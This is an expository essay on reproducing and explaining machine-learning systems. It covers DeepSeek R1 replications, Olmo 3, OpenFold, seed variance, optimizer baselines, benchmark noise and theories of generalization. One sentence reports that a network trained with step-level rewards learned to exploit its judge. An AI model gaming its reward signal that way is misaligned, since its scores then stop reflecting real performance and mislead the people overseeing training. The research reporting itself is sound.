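advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the update makes the tokens of the right answers more probable. A question that the network always gets right or always gets wrong contributes nothing to the update, because every reward equals the average.

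R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the same base network and alternated fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning. A longer version of the paper lists the learning rates, numbers of steps and types of training questions, including 26,000 questions in mathematics. It reports a cost of $294,000, excluding the base network, which cost about $5.6 million to train. But DeepSeek has not released the questions, the 800,000 examples used for fine-tuning or the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data.

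Within days Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project to supply the missing pieces, which its announcement, *Open-R1*, identified as the datasets and the training code. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company meant to finish in a few weeks, using a cluster of 768 processors. It planned first to reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally to go through all the stages from a base network to a finished reasoning model.

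The project page for Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) marks only the first step as complete, with a date of 26 May 2025. That step involves distillation, or training a small network to imitate a large one's answers. Hugging Face and DeepSeek started from the same 7-billion-weight network in Alibaba's Qwen family, but Hugging Face had to choose its own data and settings. By spring 2026, nobody had added code to the project for about seven months, according to the repository index Ecosyste.ms.

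| | Hugging Face's model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 350,000 | about 800,000 |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.00008 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4% | 37.4% |

The two models score about equally well on three of the four tests, although their recipes differ in every setting in the table. This shows that the result is not very sensitive to those settings, not that Hugging Face had recovered DeepSeek's recipe. Hugging Face's examples also came from R1 itself, so the experiment doesn't show how to make an R1 without already having one.

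Hugging Face also reran DeepSeek's six small models on the published tests, which is reproducibility in the strict sense. On three of the tests, every score came within 2.4 points of DeepSeek's. On AIME 2024, the scores ranged from 2.2 points above DeepSeek's to 7.0 points below. Hugging Face thought the discrepancies probably came from the number of answers sampled per question, which it had to guess because the paper it was working from didn't give it. The longer version of the paper gives the number for AIME as 64, the same number Hugging Face used, so this can't explain the differences on that test. Averages over 64 answers to each of 30 problems should differ by only a point or two by chance. Some other difference in the set-up, perhaps in the wording of the prompts or the numerical precision, must account for most of the seven points.

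In March 2025 a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that its first attempt at DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, on a Qwen network with 32 billion weights, reached 30 per cent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent for the same network. After several changes, the team reached 50 per cent. The largest gain, eight points, came from discarding questions on which the network's answers were all right or all wrong.

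The team also changed the clip ratio, which limits how far a single update can move a token's probability. At the usual value of 0.2, an update stops raising the probability once it has grown by a fifth, so a token at 1 per cent can rise only to about 1.2 per cent. Unusual reasoning steps therefore stay rare even when they lead to right answers. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and gained two points. DeepSeek's first report included this setting only as an unexplained symbol in a formula. In the longer version, Guo and colleagues give a value of 10 for R1's first round of reinforcement learning and write that the setting plays a crucial role.

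### What written descriptions leave out

The sociologist Harry Collins studied the same difficulty in a physical technology. A Canadian defence laboratory had developed the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure, and by the early 1970s several British laboratories were trying to build their own. Collins interviewed the people involved and reported in 1974 that he had found nobody who built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with people at a laboratory that already had one, though contact did not guarantee success.

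The builders may have left out details without meaning to hide them. Collins later described a wire in the laser that had to be short. People who copied a working laser kept the wire short without knowing that its length mattered, so they would not have thought to write it down. Collins called such know-how tacit knowledge, a term he took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

This problem should be smaller for software, because a program contains every setting its writers used, including those they gave no thought to. This is a strong argument for releasing training code as well as a paper. But code leaves out what its writers tried and abandoned. DeepSeek also published some of these attempts. Its researchers had tried to reward the network for each correct step as well as for the final answer, but they found it hard to define a step in general and to judge whether one was correct, and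 the network learned to exploit the judge. Researchers usually share such failures in conversation, if at all.

### Olmo 3 and OpenFold

Olmo 3 is a fully open model, which means the Allen Institute released its data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) along with the final weights. The data include both the exact mixture of tokens used in training and the larger pool they came from. The institute also published the training logs, so a team that wants to retrain the model has to guess very little. It followed the same policy with the model's predecessor, for which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) promised everything "required to reproduce and expand on the models".

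Some of what the team would copy has no explanation, though. To set the learning rate for fine-tuning the 32-billion-weight Think model, Ettinger and colleagues tried four values in parallel for 36 hours, each on 256 processors, and continued with what worked best. They say the theory of post-training is "less developed", so they have to find good settings for each base network by experiment. An outsider can copy the chosen rate, but neither they nor the Allen Institute could have derived it from theory.

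No outside team appears to have retrained the 32-billion-weight model from scratch, so it is unclear how close a rebuild would come. Outside researchers use parts of the release instead. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used the checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training, for Olmo 3 and several similar families. It recorded a digital fingerprint of every file so that anyone repeating the work can confirm they have the same weights. For many questions, these checkpoints are more useful than a second Olmo 3 because researchers can use them to find the stage at which a behaviour appears.

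OpenFold is a successful rebuild of a less general system, AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had released the weights, the prediction code and a long technical description, but not the training code or the full training data. A team led by Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote its own training code, computed the missing comparisons of related protein sequences at great expense, and trained the network from random weights. The team reported in *Nature Methods* in 2024 that OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

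Rebuilding the system let the team run experiments that would have been impossible with only the finished weights. The team retrained the network on smaller sets of proteins and found that less than a tenth of the data was enough to reach nearly the same accuracy early in training. When the team withheld almost all the proteins containing certain kinds of structure, the network still predicted those structures fairly well. Predictions made during training also showed that the network learned helices before sheets. Matching AlphaFold's accuracy did not, however, answer the questions about protein folding.

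### When a rebuilt system is the same

OpenFold matches AlphaFold's accuracy, but that makes them the same only in a fairly weak sense. OpenFold's weights differ from AlphaFold's, and would differ even if DeepMind had released everything. The starting weights, and usually the order of the training examples, depend on a seed, which is the number that starts the program's random-number generator. A different seed produces different trained weights.

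Requiring identical weights would be too strict a test anyway, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. The feed-forward layer of microgpt, Karpathy's 200-line language model, expands its input to 64 numbers. Swapping two of these numbers, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, leaves the model's function unchanged. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to order 64 items, so that many arrangements of the weights describe the same model.

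Matching test scores is too loose a standard for judging whether a system has been reproduced. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language network from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 started from the same pretrained weights, and only the random seed changed. The copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test, but between 0 and 66 per cent on questions that exchanged subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

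Pretraining may vary less from run to run. The PolyPythias project, published in 2025, trained small language models of five sizes with ten random seeds each. Training followed a very similar course across seeds, except in a few runs that went wrong partway. But the largest of these models had 410 million weights, and nobody can afford to train a frontier model ten times to check whether the same holds at that scale.

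Different training recipes can also produce nearly equal scores on a test. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think and Qwen 3, both with 32 billion weights, scored 80.6 and 80.8 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, but 57.5 and 67.3 per cent on graduate-level science questions. Someone trying to rebuild Qwen 3 therefore could not confirm success from the mathematics score alone.

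How similar a rebuild must be depends on the claim it is meant to support. A claim about a training recipe concerns what the recipe usually produces, so testing it properly takes several seeds and more than one kind of test. A claim about a particular network, such as that it can't handle sentences whose subject and object have been swapped, may be true of that network but false of others trained with the same recipe. Checking it requires the original weights.

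### What closed developers disclose

Outsiders can't try to rebuild the most capable systems, because the companies that make them disclose too little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle.

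Part of the drop may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies, so it doesn't prove that each company became more secretive. The index also covers matters irrelevant to rebuilding, such as how people use the models. But training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and nobody can rebuild a model without knowing about both. Companies have reasons for this besides competition, including copyright lawsuits and the risk of misuse. Those reasons may justify the secrecy, but it still prevents outsiders from checking the work.

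### Does understanding require rebuilding?

Rebuilding a system by running its original code is not enough to understand it. A team with a few million dollars could follow the Allen Institute's instructions exactly and know no more about the finished network than the institute does. Rebuilding from a written description is a better test of knowledge, because the rebuilders have to rediscover whatever the description leaves out. If they succeed, they have shown that the description contains what is needed. They still may not know which parts of it were necessary, as with Hugging Face's 7-billion-weight model, or why the method works.

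It is harder to say whether rebuilding is necessary. Researchers can study a network in great detail without being able to make another. Lu and colleagues, for instance, did not need to retrain ESMFold to find out how it uses electric charge. A company could in principle understand its own model completely and tell nobody, but that understanding would not be scientific, because other people could not check it. On this view, the main purpose of requiring a rebuild is to make knowledge public.

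A stronger reason to require that a system can be rebuilt is to test explanations of its success. If nobody can retrain it with one ingredient changed, it is hard to tell whether an explanation is correct or merely plausible. Outsiders who cannot see the training data also cannot rule out that a model did well on a test because the data included the questions. Ettinger and colleagues describe how this has distorted research on reinforcement learning. Most of that research starts from open-weight models with undisclosed data, and when those data include the test questions, meaningless rewards can raise scores as much as correct ones do. Several published claims about training methods have failed for similar reasons. The Allen Institute therefore released a version of Olmo 3 for such experiments, with all the data open and the overlap with the reinforcement-learning questions removed.

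Cost is a practical objection to the requirement, and the usual answer is to rebuild on a small scale. Ettinger and colleagues developed their own recipe on networks of 7 billion weights or fewer before applying it to the one with 32 billion. But DeepSeek's experience shows that small-scale tests can mislead. Guo and colleagues first tried pure reinforcement learning on networks with 7 and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, while networks of 32 billion and more improved substantially. A team that had tested DeepSeek's claim only on the two smaller networks would have reported a failure to replicate. Size cannot be the only condition, because DeepSeek also obtained a clear gain from a different 7-billion-weight network specialized in mathematics. Guo and colleagues do not establish what the other conditions are.

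## Knowledge that others can build on

Another team can copy DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, but it must pay for the training run to find out whether its own network will improve. To build on a result, others need to know which ingredient produced the gain and under what conditions. Watt's discovery of where Newcomen's engine wasted steam gave them this kind of knowledge, because anyone with a similar engine could use it to work out what to change.

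Reusing code or weights is different from building on knowledge. Many teams fine-tune a pretrained network such as Qwen for their own purposes. They benefit from whatever Alibaba's engineers got right without learning what it was. If they later want to train a different network on different data, they can't tell from the weights which of the engineers' choices to keep.

A usable result also needs a fair comparison. If a new method raises a score by five points, other teams need to know what its inventors compared it with and how much the score varies by chance.

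### Complaints from 1976 and 2018

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott mocked several habits of his colleagues and admitted to them himself. One was the "wishful mnemonic", where a programmer calls a routine UNDERSTAND and then treats the name as evidence of what the routine does. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something. Ireson-Paine's summary, which has the same title, recounts McDermott's story of a researcher who lists the flaws of version I of a program and then behaves as if version II already existed. Other researchers can't build on version II because it was never written. McDermott added that other fields probably had equally bad faults.

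By 2018 the programs existed and performed well. The complaint now, made by Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, was that many papers introduce several changes at once and report only the combined gain. Sometimes a single change produces the gain, but readers conclude that they need all of them. The usual remedy is ablation, removing one change at a time and measuring the effect on performance.

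Lipton and Steinhardt's clearest example concerns the LSTM, the main type of language network before the transformer. Researchers had published a series of new architectures, each apparently better than the last. Gábor Melis and colleagues then tuned the settings of old and new networks with equal care, and plain LSTMs, hardly changed since 1997, performed best. The gains had come from better settings, so a paper on how to choose settings might have helped other teams more than the new architectures did.

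Lipton and Steinhardt also warned that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. One difficulty is that a method's parts interact. Philip Agre, an AI researcher who became a critic of the field, argued in a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023) that any worthwhile system needs several interlocking methods, and that the established ones can distort a new one. So if engineers have tuned a system around one part, removing that part may make it seem more important than it is.

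### How an untuned baseline creates a gain

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Microgpt uses Adam, and most developers of large models have used a close relative called AdamW. Researchers have proposed many replacements, often claiming that they train a network 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of them against AdamW. They measured the advantage as

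speed-up = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss ÷ tokens the new optimizer needs

Inventors of a new optimizer overstate its speed-up when they tune it but leave AdamW at a setting that somebody else chose. Several optimizer papers took their AdamW baseline from the published recipe for GPT-3, in which the learning rate peaks at 0.0006. When Wen and colleagues changed only this learning rate, AdamW became nearly twice as fast. To illustrate, suppose a new optimizer brings a network with 100 million weights to some loss in 2 billion tokens, while AdamW at the GPT-3 learning rate needs 4 billion. The speed-up is 2. With the better learning rate, AdamW would need about 2.1 billion tokens, and the speed-up would fall to 1.05.

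Using the same settings for every optimizer isn't fair either. Weight decay, for example, steadily shrinks the weights during training. AdamW did best with a weight decay of about 0.1, and an optimizer called Lion with about 0.6. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no further change helped. They did this for several network sizes and amounts of data, then used the results to predict good settings for a network with 1.2 billion weights.

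No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion weights the speedup shrank to about 1.1 times, and the resulting networks did no better on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The fastest optimizers also do up to 10 per cent more arithmetic at every step, even in good implementations, which could cancel most of the advantage at that size.

The best choice also depended on the amount of data. An optimizer called Muon did best with up to four times the usual 20 tokens per weight, but two others, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times. A concurrent benchmark by Andrei Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below an optimizer called Mars, which Muon had beaten in Wen and colleagues' tests. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Semenov's team used at most 100,000 tokens per update in its most thoroughly tuned experiments, while Wen's team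 used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, and Mars is designed to reduce noise. If they are right, both rankings are correct for their own batch sizes, and an engineer who doesn't know the batch size behind a ranking can't make much use of it.

None of these experiments went beyond 1.2 billion weights. The fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion, but Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a far larger model, with a version of Muon. Finding out whether Muon was the better choice for K2 would require training a second K2 with a well-tuned AdamW.

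### Gains smaller than the noise

Even against a fair baseline, a gain can be luck. The AIME 2024 mathematics test has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Reasoning models usually pick their tokens partly at random and get different questions right on different runs. For a network with a 29 per cent chance on every question, the standard deviation of the score from run to run would be

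√(0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.083, or about 8 points

In practice it is often smaller, because a network gets some questions right, and others wrong, nearly every time. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured 4.8 points for DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion weights. They then retested models that other teams had made from it with reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs.

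| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in these models or in STILL-3, but a clear one in DeepScaleR. Their judgement of STILL-3 may be a little too strict. In their main chart, they compare each gain with the spread of single runs. That is the right test for a claim based on one run, but an average over ten runs is about three times as precise. By that measure, STILL-3's six-point gain on the 2024 questions seems unlikely to be due to chance. But the gain shrinks to less than two points on the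 2025 questions, so the model may have learned something specific to the older test.

Two other findings held up better. Reinforcement learning produced clear gains when it started from a pretrained network instead of a distilled one, though these were usually smaller than the gains from ordinary instruction tuning. Several teams, using different sets of examples, also improved models by fine-tuning them on reasoning written by a larger model. One of them, OpenThinker, raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 12.3 to 30.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 7.3 to 26.0 per cent on AIME 2025. Other teams can use that result because they know both what to train on and what kind of network it improves.

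Some developers give similar warnings about their own scores. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) says it is questionable to base comparisons on a single run through the 30 questions of AIME 2025, and that even two sets of five runs can differ.

Running a finished network many times does not show how much luck affected its training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when a 35-billion-weight network was fine-tuned to reason in Greek, its accuracy varied more across three training runs that differed only in random seed than it did under any change of data or recipe that the team tried. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents try to improve a small Qwen model, most standard deviations over three training seeds were between one and three points, but one reached 6.9.

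A better test can reduce measurement noise. *DERELAB* (2026) generates its own reasoning questions, and the scores of eight models hardly changed over 20 fresh sets. Those scores are therefore reliable, but they do not show how a second model trained with the same recipe would score.

### Where the gains in efficiency came from

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms had reduced the computation needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

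The first experiments were ablations on a small transformer, changing one component at a time and measuring how much computation was needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings, including the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9. A team that multiplies gains from separate papers will therefore overestimate the combined saving.

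Most of the remaining efficiency gain seems to depend on scale. At an easy target for the loss, a modern transformer needed about an eighth of the computation that an LSTM did, and at a harder target about one twenty-ninth. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the computing budgets of 2023. They also calculated what developers gained by adopting the Chinchilla rule, which trains smaller models on more data than an earlier rule recommended. Their estimates are 352 for the transformer, 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for everything else:

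352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and on that scale the first two gains make up 88 per cent of the total. Ho and colleagues' estimate is about 6.5 times as large as the combined gain. Better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens may explain some of the difference.

The figure of 352 is much less certain than the ablation results. The largest network tested had 29 million weights, and extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models would greatly magnify a small error in the measured trend. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. In that case, part of the transformer's apparent advantage would come from an undertuned baseline, as it did for the optimizers.

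If the scale effect is real, a single number cannot describe how good an innovation is. For example, a mixture-of-experts transformer uses only some of its weights for each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year as computing budgets increase, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A laboratory with little computing power would gain less from innovations whose advantage grows with scale, and could easily reject a good one because it looked unimpressive in a small test.

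### Benchmarks in place of theory

The statistician David Donoho thinks a field can accumulate results quickly without settling any of this in theory. His *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) attributes AI's recent progress to sharing data, sharing code, and competing on common benchmarks with a public leaderboard. Where all three are routine, a researcher can rerun the best existing method within minutes, change something and see whether the score rises. Others can adopt good changes at once, and thousands of people end up searching for the next improvement.

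Donoho does not think deep learning was essential to this progress, because contests had driven large improvements in speech, face and fingerprint recognition in earlier decades with other techniques. He also admits that he and many other mathematical scientists at first found it hard to accept that a whole field could work this way without theorems. Simon and colleagues, who want a theory of deep learning, also concede that theory plays little part in everyday practice. The speed of the progress is strong evidence for Donoho's view that systems can be improved without theory.

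Researchers accumulate working programs this way, along with facts about how each one scores on a given test. Sharing also makes mistakes easier to correct. Hochlehnert and colleagues could retest the reasoning models because other teams had published the weights, and Wen and colleagues released their code and training records for others to check.

A leaderboard ranks complete entries, so researchers don't automatically learn which ingredient mattered. Donoho warns that a winning method may be a set of random tweaks that won by chance, and that competitions don't inevitably produce lasting knowledge. He relies on researchers to examine one another's methods. They did eventually examine the optimizers, but only after many papers had copied the weak AdamW baseline, because easy copying spreads bad comparisons as quickly as good ideas.

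Donoho's argument also applies less well to the strongest systems, whose developers keep their methods secret. He recognizes that when contestants keep their methods secret, others have nothing to build on. Competitors could learn from GPT-6 Astra's scores that such results were possible, but they could learn little about how to achieve them.

Benchmark results are also a poor guide to cases that nobody has tried. Yarin Gal (2015), in *The Science of Deep Learning*, gives the example of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training so that it doesn't fit the training data too closely. Dropout worked well in many networks, but Gal counted at least five attempts to apply it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, and all had limited success. His explanation of dropout, based on probability theory, implied that the same parts should stay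 switched off at every step of a sequence. His preliminary tests supported this, and other researchers later adopted the rule for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

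## Explaining why a system succeeds

Gal's theory of dropout was useful because engineers could use it to work out how to apply dropout in a kind of network where earlier attempts had mostly failed. The usual explanation for why a general AI system succeeds is that training reduced its loss, which is true but gives engineers no such guidance. Philosophers of science have long argued about what an explanation needs besides truth, and their proposals help identify what this one lacks.

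### What an explanation has to do

Carl Hempel held that scientists explain an event by deriving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the conditions that he and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. The premises must be true, the event must follow from them logically, and the argument must depend on at least one law of nature. An astronomer can explain the position of Mars on a given date by deriving it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their earlier positions and velocities. Hempel thought such an argument gives understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected. When the laws are statistical, he required them to make the event highly probable.

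The argument "it succeeds because training reduced its loss" is missing a premise. Training reduces the loss on examples the network has seen, but success means doing well on new ones. The missing premise is a general statement of when low training loss comes with good performance on new examples, and it would supply most of the explanation. If success only meant low loss on the training data, the argument would be valid but circular.

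A complete derivation can still fail to explain its conclusion. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light. One can also derive the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave another example. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not become pregnant. The premises are true, but the pills are irrelevant. These examples suggest that an explanation has to cite causes.

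The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes James Woodward's test for whether one thing explains another. The test is whether the second would change if we changed the first in an ideal experiment, where any effect on the second comes only through that change. A good explanation lets people work out how the outcome would have differed under a range of such changes. If Jones, a man, takes birth control pills, they don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Woodward's account doesn't require laws. Hooke's rule, that a spring's pull is proportional to how far it is stretched, explains the pull within limits, although it fails once the spring is overstretched.

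By Woodward's test, the fall in loss explains a little. If Karpathy had stopped training microgpt after a few steps, the loss would have been higher and the names worse. But nobody can tell from the fall in loss what would have happened with different data, fewer weights or another optimizer, and engineers have to make those choices when they design the next system.

Critics of Woodward's account argue that it always favours the most detailed explanation, because more detail answers more questions about what would have happened. This objection is especially relevant to neural networks, because anyone who has a network's weights can find out what it would do with a different input, or with one weight changed, by running it. By that measure, a copy of the weights would be an excellent explanation of the network.

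Henk de Regt's account excludes such a copy. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2003) argues that scientists gain understanding from theories that are intelligible to them. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) explains that, by this criterion, scientists must be able to recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. An oracle that always predicted correctly would not be a theory, because nobody could see how its predictions arose. Someone told only that a network's loss has fallen can foresee that it will predict text better, but not whether it can add three-digit numbers.

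What counts as intelligible depends on the scientists' skills, and some philosophers deny that an explanation has to be intelligible at all. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues describe the view that a model can explain something even if people barely understand the model. The four-part standard is about what people understand, so it needs a condition like de Regt's even if explanations don't have to be intelligible.

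Colaço and colleagues also advise researchers to specify what they want to explain, because two scientists who disagree about whether a model explains something may have different questions in mind. "Why does this system succeed?" can mean at least three things: why a training recipe produces networks that fit their data and also handle new inputs, why a particular model does well on a particular task, or why a single model does well on so many tasks.

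### Networks that fit random labels

Statistical learning theory may supply the premise missing from the derivation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the classical theory limits the generalization gap, the difference between error on the training data and error on new data from the same source. The limit depends on capacity, which is how flexibly the available functions can fit arbitrary data. If a straight line passes close to a thousand points, the points probably follow a line, because a line could not have fitted a thousand arbitrary points. Networks with more weights than training examples are much more flexible than a line.

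Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured how flexible neural networks are. They trained several standard networks to name the objects in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as frogs and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Every network in the table fitted at least 99.8 per cent of its training labels, whether the labels were real or random.

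| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 10.48% |

On ImageNet, with over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

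This rules out capacity as the explanation of why these networks generalize:

1. A network's capacity depends on all the functions it could compute, so it is the same whichever labels the researchers use.
2. Those functions include the one that memorized the random labels, which has a generalization gap of about 90 points.
3. A limit that covers all the functions must therefore allow a gap of at least 90 points.
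4. The same limit applies to the Inception network trained on true labels, whose gap was only about 14 points, so it gives no reason to expect so small a gap.

Common precautions against overfitting, such as penalizing large weights or training on randomly cropped pictures, are not enough to explain why a network succeeds on new pictures. The Inception network scored 89.05 per cent on new pictures with both precautions and still scored 85.75 per cent with neither.

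In Woodward's terms, Zhang and colleagues changed the labels and held the rest of the recipe fixed. This showed that generalization depends on a real relation between pictures and labels, but not how the network uses that relation. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, mentions a similar case, in which a scientist knows that oxygen is a decisive factor in a reaction but doesn't understand why. Networks trained on random labels do more than memorize them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such training can help a network learn a later task from new pictures, but can hurt when the later layers have become too specialized.

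### Wilson's reply

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theorists had suitable tools decades before these experiments. One is a bound that depends on the particular network that training finds instead of on everything the architecture could compute. For error rates, it takes this form:

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. P is the credence the theorist gives the network before seeing the data, and the credences for all possible networks add up to no more than 1. If the theorist favours networks that can be stored in small files, P is roughly 1/2 raised to the power of the number of bits in the network's file.

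CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. With δ at 0.05, the gap is at most about 8 points for a network that compresses to 1,000 bits and at most 33 for one that compresses to 16,000 bits. Memorizing 50,000 random choices among ten labels takes about 166,000 bits under any compression scheme. The bound is then 107 points, which does not restrict the gap. This is the right result, because that network does no better than chance on new pictures. The bound therefore distinguishes between the two networks, whereas capacity did not. Wilson cites other researchers' guarantee, which holds with at least 95 per cent probability, that a network with millions of weights would have an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

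Wilson also reproduces the puzzling behaviour with a polynomial, a model familiar from school algebra. It has powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power, so it uses high powers only when low ones can't fit the data. It follows a simple curve sensibly but can also fit pure noise. Wilson calls this a soft bias, because the polynomial can represent almost anything but the penalty favours simple functions. The surprising behaviour of networks that fit random labels is therefore not unique to networks.

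This comes much closer to an explanation in Hempel's sense. But the derivation assumes that the trained network compresses well, which researchers have to check for each network. Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks often end up more compressible. His tentative answer is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize greatly outnumber those that overfit. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew weights at random until they fit the training data, and the resulting networks were competitive with ones trained by gradient descent. If that holds beyond small experiments, the optimizer matters less to generalization than many researchers have assumed.

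Sterkenburg and colleagues, in a preliminary version of their paper, criticize explanations based on simplicity. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions. In newer explanations, "simplicity" means a property of one trained network, such as small weights or a short description, without a theorem that connects this property to generalization. Wilson's bound is such a theorem, so the criticism does not apply to it directly, but a weaker form does. The bound holds for any shares of credence fixed in advance, including shares that favour complicated networks, so it cannot show that favouring simple ones is right. Favouring compressible networks helps only if the regularities in pictures and text are also compressible, which is a plausible assumption about the world but not a result of the theory.

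### Batch normalization

An account of why training works also has to cover how gradient descent manages to fit the data. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalization, which made this much easier. For each activation, the network subtracts the average over the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and rescales the result:

output = γ × (activation − batch average) ÷ batch standard deviation + β

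Training adjusts γ and β along with the other weights. With batch normalization, Ioffe and Szegedy's image classifier matched the accuracy of an earlier one in a fourteenth of the training steps, and the method soon became standard.

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the faster training they got with batch normalization to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. When training changes the early layers of a network, the later layers receive inputs with a different average and spread and have to adapt again. Batch normalization keeps both steadier. In his speech comparing machine learning to alchemy, Rahimi cited this explanation as one that people repeated without evidence, and Lipton and Steinhardt later made the same complaint.

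Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested the explanation in 2018. After each normalization step, they added random noise whose average and spread changed constantly, so the later layers received less stable inputs than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as fast as one with batch normalization and no added noise, and faster than one without batch normalization. The team also measured how much the gradient for one layer changed when the layers before it were updated. Batch normalization did not reduce this change and sometimes increased it. The supposed cause, like Jones's pills, had little effect on the outcome.

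Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. A gradient gives the best direction only at the current setting of the weights. If the loss changes abruptly nearby, a large step in that direction may increase it. With batch normalization, the loss and its gradient changed more gradually along the path of training, so larger steps were safe. They proved a version of this for a single normalized layer. They also found a similar speed-up with other kinds of normalization, which do not stabilize the inputs in the same way.

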